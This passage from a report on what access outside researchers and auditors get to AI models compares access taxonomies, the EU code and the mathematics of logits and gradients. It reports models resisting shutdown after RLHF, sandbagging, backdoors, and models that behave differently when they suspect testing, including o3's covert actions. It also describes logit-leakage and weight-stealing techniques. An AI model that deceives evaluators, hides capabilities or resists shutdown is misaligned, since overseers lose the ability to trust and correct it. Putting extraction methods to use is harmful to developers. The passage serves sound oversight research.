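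Eight interviewees complained that APIs came with too little information about the models. One mentioned complaints that OpenAI swapped models without notice, so a model could change partway through a study. Another team couldn't tell whether OpenAI's fine-tuning service updated the whole model or only a small added part. They guessed it was the small part and fine-tuned a second model the same way so they could compare the two.

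Missing information can also make a result hard to interpret. One interviewee cited the finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models less willing to be shut down. The models may have learned this from training examples that encouraged it. If there were no such examples, they developed the tendency without anyone training them to, which is much more worrying. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened because they couldn't see the data. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues make the same complaint three years later in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). They argue that many experiments support valid conclusions only if certain assumptions hold, and that researchers can currently check those assumptions only for open-weight models.

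Several interviewees said researchers could learn a lot about a model's behaviour just by sampling from it, if they could afford enough samples for statistically significant results. Those working on evaluations cared less about architecture, because their tests would work on any language model that returned text.

Model size was a harder limit. Seven of the 12 brought up abilities that appear only in large models. One gave the example of telling a model to let X stand for sunflowers and then talking about X. GPT-4 managed this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so there was little point in studying the ability in that model. The example is now dated, because Mistral Large 4, whose weights are public, has about 50 times as many parameters as that open model. But the problem remains for anyone studying behaviour that first appears in the best closed models.

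Interpretability researchers wanted the most access. One interviewee said "You'd need everything", including full access to the model's code. Another thought researchers could map some structures inside a model without seeing the numbers themselves, but a third objected that this would still reveal a lot about the architecture. The interviewees agreed that interpretability tools were immature but disagreed about whether they would ever be good enough to check a model for deception. One compared the field to neuroscience, which the interviewee thought had made little progress in 30 years on understanding how the brain works.

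Bucknall and Trager combined the count and the interviews into a chart of the access that each research area needs. They treated a kind of access as needed if it was essential for at least some valuable projects that were practical at the time.

| Area | Access that some projects can't do without |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Fine-tuning, model families and model information |
| Evaluation | Repeated sampling and model families; fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities; model information and training data to explain the results |
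| Interpretability | Inspecting and modifying both weights and activations |
| Robustness | Fine-tuning and gradients |

Evaluation has the longest row because it covers both finding out what a model does and explaining why. Sampling is often enough for the first, but the second requires information about the model and its data that sampling can't provide. The robustness row has the weakest support because it is based on seven papers and no interviews.

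### The research API

Bucknall and Trager propose that developers offer a "research API", either built on the commercial API or run separately with tighter security. It would provide five features in addition to extensive sampling.

- **Model information.** Researchers would learn which model they are using, roughly how large it is, how the developer fine-tuned it and what data went into it. Only the most trusted would get the sensitive details, and they would have to keep them secret.
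- **Logits and sampling algorithms.** Researchers would see the probabilities behind the output and could change how the software draws tokens.
- **Stable versions.** Old models would remain available after new ones came out, so that others could repeat a study.
- **Fine-tuning.** Everyone would get at least the supervised kind, with an explanation of the procedure, and trusted researchers with a demonstrated need would get more.
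- **Model families.** Researchers could compare models that differ in one respect, such as size, to find out what causes a difference in behaviour.

The secrecy condition may prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on confidential information. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge this and leave researchers to weigh it when they apply.

The case for logits is partly mathematical. Perplexity, a standard measure of a language model, shows how well the model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $t$, and the text has $n$ tokens, then

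$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245. Their negative logarithms are 0.408 and 1.406, which average 0.907, and $e^{0.907}$ is about 2.48. The model did about as well as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. A researcher who sees only the model's replies doesn't have these probabilities.

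The research API would leave out all nine entries for inspecting and modifying internals because, according to Bucknall and Trager, internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. This exclusion leaves very little for interpretability, the largest group in their count with 25 of the 66 papers. They expect access to internals to become important if the methods mature. In August 2023, none of the three commercial APIs they checked let researchers read activations, so the proposal wouldn't have narrowed this gap between outsiders and lab staff.

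It would not help researchers who study how developers train models from scratch either, or those who need many people to label data. Bucknall and Trager also want each project to receive the minimum access it needs, with more trust required for more sensitive access, and they suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could decide case by case. They admit that somebody would first have to settle what counts as research and who qualifies for each tier. Kembery and Reed's matrix leaves much the same judgments open.

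### What else scrutiny requires

A second list from 2023 takes in more than the model. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, set out six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. They break access down into nine items:

1. Efficient sampling, including logits and a choice of sampling algorithms
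2. Fine-tuning
3. The base model, without its safety measures
4. Model families and previous versions
5. Model internals, such as activations, attention and embeddings
6. Training data
7. All the components of the deployed system
8. Data from third parties on the system's impact
9. Model information

Most of these match entries in Bucknall and Trager's list. The agreement isn't independent support, because both of them also worked on the ASPIRE paper, which refers readers to their taxonomy for details. The ASPIRE list is less detailed on internals and doesn't mention modifying them. It also sets a lower requirement for training data, since an account of where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it may make access to the data itself unnecessary.

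Items 7 and 8 are the main additions. Item 7 matters because an evaluator who tests the model alone may misjudge how the whole product behaves. AI developers can't provide the data in item 8 because it isn't theirs. For instance, researchers would need data from social media companies to learn whether AI-written disinformation is spreading. Even all 19 kinds of access on Bucknall and Trager's list wouldn't answer that question.

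The other ASPIRE requirements also affect access. On independence, Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever decides on access can in practice veto the whole investigation. They suggest that a government body or a public-private partnership could build the research API instead, and that a third party could run it. Bucknall and Trager also consider an independent intermediary, but address their main recommendation to the developers.

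The basic question behind the taxonomy was still open in 2025, when Reuel and colleagues, with Bucknall as joint lead author, asked which research and auditing methods are possible at each level of access, from querying a model to seeing all of its internals. They also asked how each form of access affects the risks of misuse and theft, and how to reconcile researchers' needs with developers' commercial and safety concerns. The 2023 count can't answer the first question because it records the access people used, not whether they could have reached the same result with less.

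Reuel and colleagues add logs of users' requests to a deployed model and the model's replies, which neither 2023 list covers in a separate entry. As far as they knew, no developer had made such logs widely available, even in a form that protects users' privacy.

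## Black-box, grey-box and white-box levels for auditors

Regulators, companies and auditors mostly speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and few people negotiate an audit from a list of 19 entries. Since 2024, researchers have tried to settle what each term includes.

### From software to AI

The terms come from software testing, where a black-box tester runs a program and checks its output, while a white-box tester can also read the source code. They don't carry over neatly to AI, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Someone could read all the code that runs a model and still have no idea how it would answer a particular question. Casper and colleagues classify access to the weights as white-box access and access to the source code as "outside-the-box" access.

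Their grey-box category covers any limited view of a model's inner workings, such as its embeddings, its activations or the probabilities of tokens. At the lightest end of the grey they define "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. Outside-the-box access varies just as widely, from a short summary known as a model card to full records of training and testing. They also list the techniques that each category permits:

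| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, and attacks that need only the model's replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks on activations, interpretability work, fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
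| Reviewing data, methods and source code | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copying the parameters | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The table's grey-box column is stricter than the definition. A grey-box auditor may see activations, yet the table rules out interpretability work, which depends on them. Casper and colleagues explain that grey-box access comes in many levels and that they chose token probabilities as a common example, so the column describes only that level. The ambiguity about activations also appears in a later scheme that uses their terms.

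They argue against relying on black-box access because there are far too many possible prompts to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones might reveal a problem. The auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

### Four things to inspect

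*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) begins with what the auditor can inspect, which may be the training data, the training procedure, the "model skeleton" (the architecture and the connections between a system's parts, without the weights), or the trained model.

Auditing the training data, the training procedure or the model's skeleton can expose a bad decision. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public didn't learn this until a whistleblower disclosed it in 2021. Cen and Alur think an audit of the training procedure might have pushed Facebook to justify the formula earlier. However, the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different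 models, so an auditor can't tell from any of them how the finished model behaves.

For the trained model, Cen and Alur rank access to the weights as strictly stronger than access to log-probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities. They rank access to log-probabilities as stronger than black-box access. In the bleach example, an auditor could work out all three probabilities from the weights, but not from a single "No". Cen and Alur put fine-tuning somewhere between queries and weights, but they don't say whether it ranks above or below log-probabilities. They conclude that no form of access is uniformly better than the others across all four objects.

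They recommend black-box access as the minimum for any audit because its results definitely describe the system being audited, and an auditor can use the same test on many systems without learning trade secrets. They accept that black-box access often isn't enough, but doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole training pipeline, since nobody can tailor an audit to every system at scale.

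This is milder than Casper and colleagues' position, and much of the difference comes from the problems each expects an audit to find. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The auditor needs to know how often the tool selects people from each group, and can measure this by querying it with a realistic set of applicants. Casper and colleagues worry about failures that ordinary tests miss, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger might never find it by sending prompts.

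To decide how much access an audit needs beyond queries, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test. They write a requirement as a function $g$, so that a system $f$ complies if $g(f) \le 0$. Suppose a rule allows the dangerous answer to the bleach question at most 1% of the time. If $p$ is the true probability of that answer, then $g(f) = p - 0.01$, and the auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

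$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \ \text{ (compliant)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad J_0: g(f) > 0 \ \text{ (non-compliant)}$$

Under the first presumption, the auditor has to prove a violation, which gives the company a reason to disclose as little as possible. Under the second, the company has to prove compliance. If the regulator accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that breaks the rule, the company needs 299 safe answers in a row, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. An auditor with log-probabilities could read $p$ for this prompt from a single query. The New York law requires "statistically significant" results but doesn't specify which presumption applies, and therefore how much evidence an audit needs or who has to supply it.

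### Charnock and colleagues' three levels

The scheme by Charnock and colleagues is meant more narrowly for external evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and the time evaluators get. It divides the information into four types and grades the disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. The team surveyed public reports by companies and evaluators to see what evaluators already receive, and drew on research with open-weight models to suggest what they might receive in future.

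From these parts they assembled three Access Levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Black-box access, minimal information | Grey-box access, substantial information | White-box access, comprehensive information |
| Model access | Queries before release; training snapshots; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; switching filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters; fine-tuning with a custom loss function |
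| Training data | Topics and sources left out; dual-use topics left in; intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected and processed the data |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public configurations for tools and data; settings such as temperature | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
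| Internal evaluations | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; tests of the safeguards |
| Safety measures | List of measures; filter design and performance; refusal logic | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the results; cases where privacy tools can support white-box access |

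Dual-use topics, such as virology, have both harmless and harmful applications. Systemic risk is the European code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

To choose a level using the last row, a developer has to estimate the model's risk before the evaluation that is supposed to measure it. A developer who wrongly believes that a new model is harmless would choose AL1, the level least likely to correct the mistake. It is also unclear why only AL3 should be for releases that depend on the results. If an AL2 evaluation of a much more capable model can't affect its release, there is little point in doing it beforehand.

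The labels don't always refer to the same access either. Charnock and colleagues list activations as grey-box access in one table and as white-box access a few lines later, apparently because a grey-box evaluator may only observe them, while a white-box evaluator may also change them. But AL2, the grey-box level, includes neither activations nor logits. An evaluator could train a probe to detect deception with the grey-box access they describe, but not with AL2.

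AL1's label, "minimal information", understates what the level includes. It already covers the design of the filters and figures on how well they perform, which are substantial information under the paper's own grading. AL2 is labelled "substantial information" but adds nothing on training data, because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more than AL1 requires. The levels partly follow what companies already do, and the information they provide increases less evenly than their names suggest.

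Charnock and colleagues set the same minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, even though they describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to repeat tests or design their own, and AL2 evaluators as having longer. An evaluator who gets a week, as some did in 2025, doesn't qualify for any level.

The scheme is still useful. It is much more specific than "grey-box", and it is expected to be corrected as practice changes. Companies can also mix levels across the three aspects. But a contract that grants "AL2" would give evaluators different things from one that grants "grey-box access and substantial information", so it would be safer to copy the scheme's items into the contract.

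### The European code

Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", the techniques that developers generally accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. AL2 corresponds to "state of the art", the forefront of research, governance and technology. AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" techniques, which go beyond the state of the art.

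They support the match with several provisions of the code:

- Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. On their reading, it requires developers to give outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with its chain of thought.
- Appendix 3.2 aims to stop evaluations from underestimating a model, including when it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They take this as a reason for some developers to offer activations or custom-loss fine-tuning.
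- Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether safety measures hold up under attack, which is why they put details of the filters in AL1.
- Appendix 3.4 covers information and time. Evaluators should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these suit the risk and the method, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Some of the access levels require a large inference from the provision. Measure 3.5 applies after release, and Charnock and colleagues extend it to tests before release, arguing that the costs and security risks are similar. This is reasonable for helpful-only models and the chain of thought, but less convincing for training snapshots, which they also include, because an early snapshot isn't the same as a finished model without safeguards. They also describe the 20 days as a requirement in some places and as an appropriate period for most evaluations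 in others, which would matter to a developer who wanted to offer 15.

The code's introductory principles give another reason to question the match between AL1 and "best practice". In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, it should be the usual standard for these models, and AL1 the exception. Charnock and colleagues warn that meeting "best practice" or even "state of the art" may not be enough to comply, but calling AL1 the minimum could still encourage developers to stop there.

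The same chapter supports grading access, since it calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. It also allows developers to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at chosen points in a model's life without applying Appendix 3. They must carry out the full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. The appendix's access terms may therefore not apply to some tests of minor updates, for which Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1.

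The code is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting of this chapter assumed that the law's systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Even for those companies, the meaning of "state of the art" is disputed. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Appendix 3.4 includes activations, gradients and logits in adequate access for a developer's own evaluators, where appropriate. If so, the code already mentions the internals that Charnock and colleagues consider beyond the state of the art for outsiders.

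The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for third-party evaluators, takes another approach in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information on training, internal evaluation results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to fine-tune it too.

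The fine-tuning rule is easy to apply because anyone can check what users are allowed to do. The rest starts with the question the evaluator wants to answer, so no one has to guess the model's risk in advance. But a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is "sufficient" as easily as about what is "appropriate".

### Levels of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, because a company could hand over its weights and still hide a second model that it uses only internally. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and access to the model is only one part of each.

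| Level | Access to the model | Access to the company | Duration | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions; chain of thought; logits; control over filters | Written statements; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; removal of all safety measures | Safety documents; records of decisions; interviews across departments; some training data | Months at least | Early to mid-2026 |
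| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment, with tamper-evident records | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely trust the company's statements. They may find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but they can't detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's evaluations themselves and check that the model they tested is the one in use. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company tries hard to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that countries might need this level to verify a treaty. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers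 and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

A separate table in the same work lists 37 sources of information in six categories. Only seven give access to the system itself, from sampling to weights. The others include records of computing use, board minutes, user complaints, and casual conversations with employees. Brundage and colleagues want this range of sources because they think auditors who examine only one component can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company. For instance, a model may refuse every dangerous request in testing while staff use a version without safeguards.

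They also define the box terms differently from Charnock and colleagues, most visibly by counting the chain of thought as grey-box access. The two works came out in the same month and share two authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, so even close collaborators haven't settled what the terms mean.

### The argument for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators now need white-box access because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model that can deceive people might behave well until release if it suspects a test. Apollo again stands to benefit, but developers have reported the same problem in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, which all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested.

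Evaluators who can read the raw chain of thought can catch remarks about being tested, but such remarks don't prove that the model's suspicion affects its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

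Models may also show internal signs of evaluation awareness, or recognition that they may be being tested, that don't appear in their written output. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs at a rate of 0.8% and, using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, unwritten signs at a rate of 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

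Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants developers that can suppress a model's awareness of tests to let outside evaluators do the same. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

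The evidence supports some of these demands better than others. The o3 experiment is the clearest sign that a model's suspicion changes its behaviour, but it required editing text, which an API could allow without exposing activations. None of the three Access Levels lists permission to edit text in this way. The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's figures, which depend on how accurately the tools identify a suspicion the model hasn't expressed. Apollo Research expects it to be harder to train a model to look innocent in its activations than in its words, but even if that is right, an evaluator could still misread the activations.

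The strongest demand is that external auditors be treated the same as internal evaluators. If a developer thinks it needs to suppress a model's awareness of being tested before it can trust its own results, it is hard to explain why outsiders should trust theirs without doing the same. But this rule wouldn't require a developer to offer a technique it doesn't use internally.

Developers object to deep access on grounds of both usefulness and security. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Evaluation awareness now makes Google's claim look weaker, at least for deception, because a model that detects a test can control its output.

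The security objections are more serious. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to activations and gradients might be able to recover parts of a model, or even its weights. Leaked notes on how an evaluator got past a filter would be useful to criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes up staff time.

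Apollo Research says only that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, and leaves the details to researchers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already provide AL2, but white-box access needs stronger protection. The risk also varies among the kinds of access Apollo requests. A developer could first offer a switch that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, since outsiders could run the experiment without seeing the model's activations.

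### What evaluators have received

In early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models used queries and limited documentation, according to Casper and colleagues. By January 2026, the best arrangements gave auditors more access. Brundage and colleagues describe pilots with METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes that included helpful-only models, chains of thought, some non-public documents, one staff interview, and private assurances from a company about particular facts. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

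Most evaluators had less access. Many had only a public API or a short period of access that rarely began more than a few weeks before release. Some who saw chains of thought got a fixed set of examples instead of the reasoning behind each reply. Companies often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the test questions, and such training could spoil later tests.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors and black-box access as typical for other outside researchers. That is true of the auditors in these pilots if seeing the chain of thought counts as grey-box access. By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, the auditors still had black-box access to the models.

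OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two government institutes more access to their safeguards, including several versions of safety filters, with details of their design, their scores and known weaknesses. This is partly AL2 access. But the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the 20 business days in AL1. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

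Access that developers had formally granted could also fail in practice. Brundage and colleagues report very low query limits and API faults that appeared only after hours of testing. Developers sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded.

Later in 2026, some evaluators got deeper access, but the arrangements became harder to place on any scale. In September, Anthropic gave some evaluators model versions without harmlessness training, which are only an AL1 item. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't query the main model, and query access is the first item on every scale. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic could exceed AL3 or fall well short of AL1, because an interpretability researcher's access differs greatly from an accountant's.

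## Which kinds of access contain others

Access A contains access B if a researcher with A can obtain everything that a researcher with B can. Describing kinds of access as a ladder implies that each step contains every step below it. If that is true, a developer who grants a high step doesn't need to list the lower ones.

Containment can be strong or weak. It is exact if A yields the same thing as B, and approximate if A yields only an estimate. It is free if the extra work is trivial, and costly if it takes many queries or a lot of computing. These two distinctions are independent of each other:

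| | Nearly free | Costly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Turning the three logits in the bleach example into probabilities | Running a model with a trillion parameters to get logits from its weights |
| Approximate | Estimating the 0.245 for "Yes" from a few hundred replies | Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million answer from replies |

The weak forms of containment matter when people negotiate access. Evaluators can estimate log-probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, though for some answers they would have to ask a hundred million times. A developer might refuse to show log-probabilities because evaluators can estimate them this way.

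### What the weights yield

Someone with the weights, the code that combines them and enough hardware can run the model and get all its activations and logits for any prompt. They can also compute gradients and use them to fine-tune the model. This is why Cen and Alur can rank weights strictly above log-probabilities. Weights alone don't give this access. The toy model's six weights are useless to someone who doesn't know that they multiply the last layer's activations, and running a frontier model requires expensive processors.

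Even exact containment allows for small numerical differences. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that OpenAI's API could return different probabilities for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. Someone running the same weights elsewhere should expect similar differences.

Gradients can reveal probabilities and activations. In the toy model, the gradient at the logit of "No" is 0.335, which is 1 minus the probability of "No", so a researcher can calculate that the probability is 0.665. The gradients for the two weights of "No" are 0.670 and 0.335. Dividing both by the logit's gradient, 0.335, gives the last layer's activations, 2 and 1. A developer who offered all these gradients but withheld probabilities and activations would withhold very little about the last layer.

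### From logits to samples

A researcher with the full list of logits can draw samples under any sampling rule. To sample at a given temperature, they apply the softmax at that temperature and draw a token from the resulting probabilities. If the rule allows only the ten most likely tokens, they drop the rest first. The samples follow exactly the same distribution as the developer's own. Sampling this way can be slow, because each new token requires another query with the previous token added to the text.

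A researcher with the full list of log-probabilities can calculate the probabilities at another temperature, but a short list isn't enough. If the API shows only the 20 most likely tokens out of 100,000, the researcher knows the total probability of the rest but not how it divides among them. Those hidden tokens would get a larger share at a higher temperature, and the researcher couldn't calculate how much larger.

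In exact arithmetic, log-probabilities contain the differences between logits but not their absolute level. Adding 100 to each of the toy model's logits gives 102, 101 and 100, but softmax still gives the same three probabilities.

However, computers round numbers, and Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that this rounding can reveal the missing constant. Their method needs an API with a logit bias, a setting that lets users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens to make those tokens more or less likely. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones. In the common 32-bit format, for instance, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32. Two sets of logits that differ only by a constant can therefore round differently after the same bias is added, and a different token can have the highest logit.

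Chen and Gong can recover two logits exactly from at most 52 one-token replies under stated conditions, including stable scores in a known range and an API that always picks the highest-scoring token. An adaptive version worked for all 128 test inputs to a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on each of three widely used programs for running models. They also describe a fix, subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias. An evaluator can learn almost nothing about behaviour from the constant itself, but the result shows that a containment proof about ideal numbers may not hold for the software a company runs.

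### From samples to probabilities

Samples give only estimates of probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of some answer and $n$ the number of independent samples. The number of samples with that answer has variance $np(1-p)$, so the share of samples with that answer has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Taking the square root gives the typical error, and dividing by $p$ expresses it as a fraction of the true value:

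$$\text{relative error} = \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}$$

To reach a relative error of $r$, a researcher needs $n = (1-p)/(pr^2)$ samples.

| True probability | Samples for 10% error | Samples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.245 | About 310 | About 31,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | About 10 million |
| 0.000001 | About 100 million | About 10 billion |

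A single log-probability reading of −6.908 replaces the 100,000 samples for the answer with a probability of 0.001, if that answer is one token long. Even with 100,000 samples, the estimate would be off by more than 10% about a third of the time, and cutting that to one time in twenty would take nearly four times as many samples. Rare answers are often the ones that matter, because a product asked the bleach question ten million times would give a one-in-a-thousand answer 10,000 times.

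Probabilities also help with ordinary tests. Bucknall and colleagues point out that reading them reduces the variance of test results without repeated sampling, and that the Brier score, a measure of probability forecasts, requires them. Suppose a multiple-choice test draws equally on two kinds of question, and the model picks the right letter with probability 0.9 on one kind and 0.3 on the other, for an average of 0.6. An evaluator who samples one answer per question records a 1 or a 0, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An evaluator who reads the probability of the right letter records 0.9 or 0.3, with a variance of 0.09. Reading probabilities on 100 questions therefore gives as precise an estimate of the average as sampling one answer to each of about 267.

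Someone trying to reconstruct a model can't always make up for missing logits by drawing more samples, at least not with a reasonable amount of computation. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows that for a class of simplified language models, no efficient method can learn every model from samples, but an efficient method can from logit queries. This is a worst-case result about simplified models, so it doesn't prove that real models have the same gap.

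### Long answers

Most dangerous answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\ln P(t_1, \ldots, t_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

Suppose each token in a particular 50-token answer has a probability of 0.5, given the tokens before it. The whole answer then has a probability of $0.5^{50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. A researcher drawing a million samples a second would wait about 36 years on average to see it once. A researcher with access to log-probabilities can calculate the answer's log-probability by adding 50 numbers.

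This works only if the API reports probabilities for text the researcher chooses. OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities for the prompt, but the company removed this option in 2023 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). An API that gives log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates can't score an answer the model almost never gives.

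Measuring a behaviour takes more than scoring one string. A model can say that mixing bleach and ammonia is safe in countless ways, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum over all of them. In principle, this sum can be calculated exactly from the logits, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ strings of just ten tokens, which is too many to add up. Sampling estimates the total directly, and works well if the behaviour is common, even if each wording is rare. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice may therefore learn more from sampling than from log-probabilities alone.

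### Gradients from scores

Someone who can only read a score may still be able to estimate its gradient. The method, called finite differences, is to change one input slightly and see how much the score moves. If $f$ is the score, $x$ the list of inputs, $\varepsilon$ a small step and $e_i$ a change in input $i$ alone, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

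Estimating a gradient by finite differences takes $d + 1$ queries for $d$ inputs, one at the starting point and one for each input. For example, if an interface accepts the toy model's two last-layer activations and returns the log-probability of "No", three queries with a step of 0.01 give an estimate close to the exact gradient.

| Activations | Log-probability of "No" | Estimated gradient | Exact gradient |
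|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −0.407606 | – | – |
| (2.01, 1) | −0.404269 | 0.334 | 0.335 |
| (2, 1.01) | −0.410063 | −0.246 | −0.245 |

The estimate depends on precise scores. If the interface rounded to three decimal places, the scores would be −0.408, −0.404 and −0.410, and the estimated gradients would be 0.4 and −0.2.

Estimating a gradient from samples is harder still, because the researcher has to estimate each log-probability before comparing two of them. Even with a larger step of 0.1, getting the first gradient to within about 10% would take around 90,000 samples for each of the two log-probabilities, although "No" is the most common answer. Approximating log-probabilities from samples and then gradients from those log-probabilities can therefore give very poor estimates.

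The number of inputs is another obstacle. A prompt of 100 tokens, with 4,096 numbers for each token, has 409,600 numerical inputs, so one gradient would take 409,601 queries. A researcher with the weights can get the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

The method doesn't work, at least in this direct form, if the interface accepts only text. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "bleach" to "water", so the researcher can't take the small step the method requires. The researcher can swap whole words and compare the scores to see what each swap does, but this doesn't give the gradient.

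For small networks that take numbers as inputs, query access can be enough to estimate gradients and recover something close to the weights. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers copied simple two-layer networks almost perfectly from their gradients, and later work that replaced gradient access with finite differences computed from queries. According to Carlini and colleagues, none of these attacks scales to commercial language models, which accept tokens, contain parts that the attacks can't handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are vastly larger.

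### How logits reveal a model's width

Some information about the weights does leak from commercial language models, including the width of the last layer, also called the hidden dimension. In symbols, let $h$ be the last layer's list of $d$ activations and $W$ the final table of weights, with a row for each token, so that the logits are $z = Wh$. Putting the logits for $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a table $Z$, and the activations as the columns of a table $H$, gives

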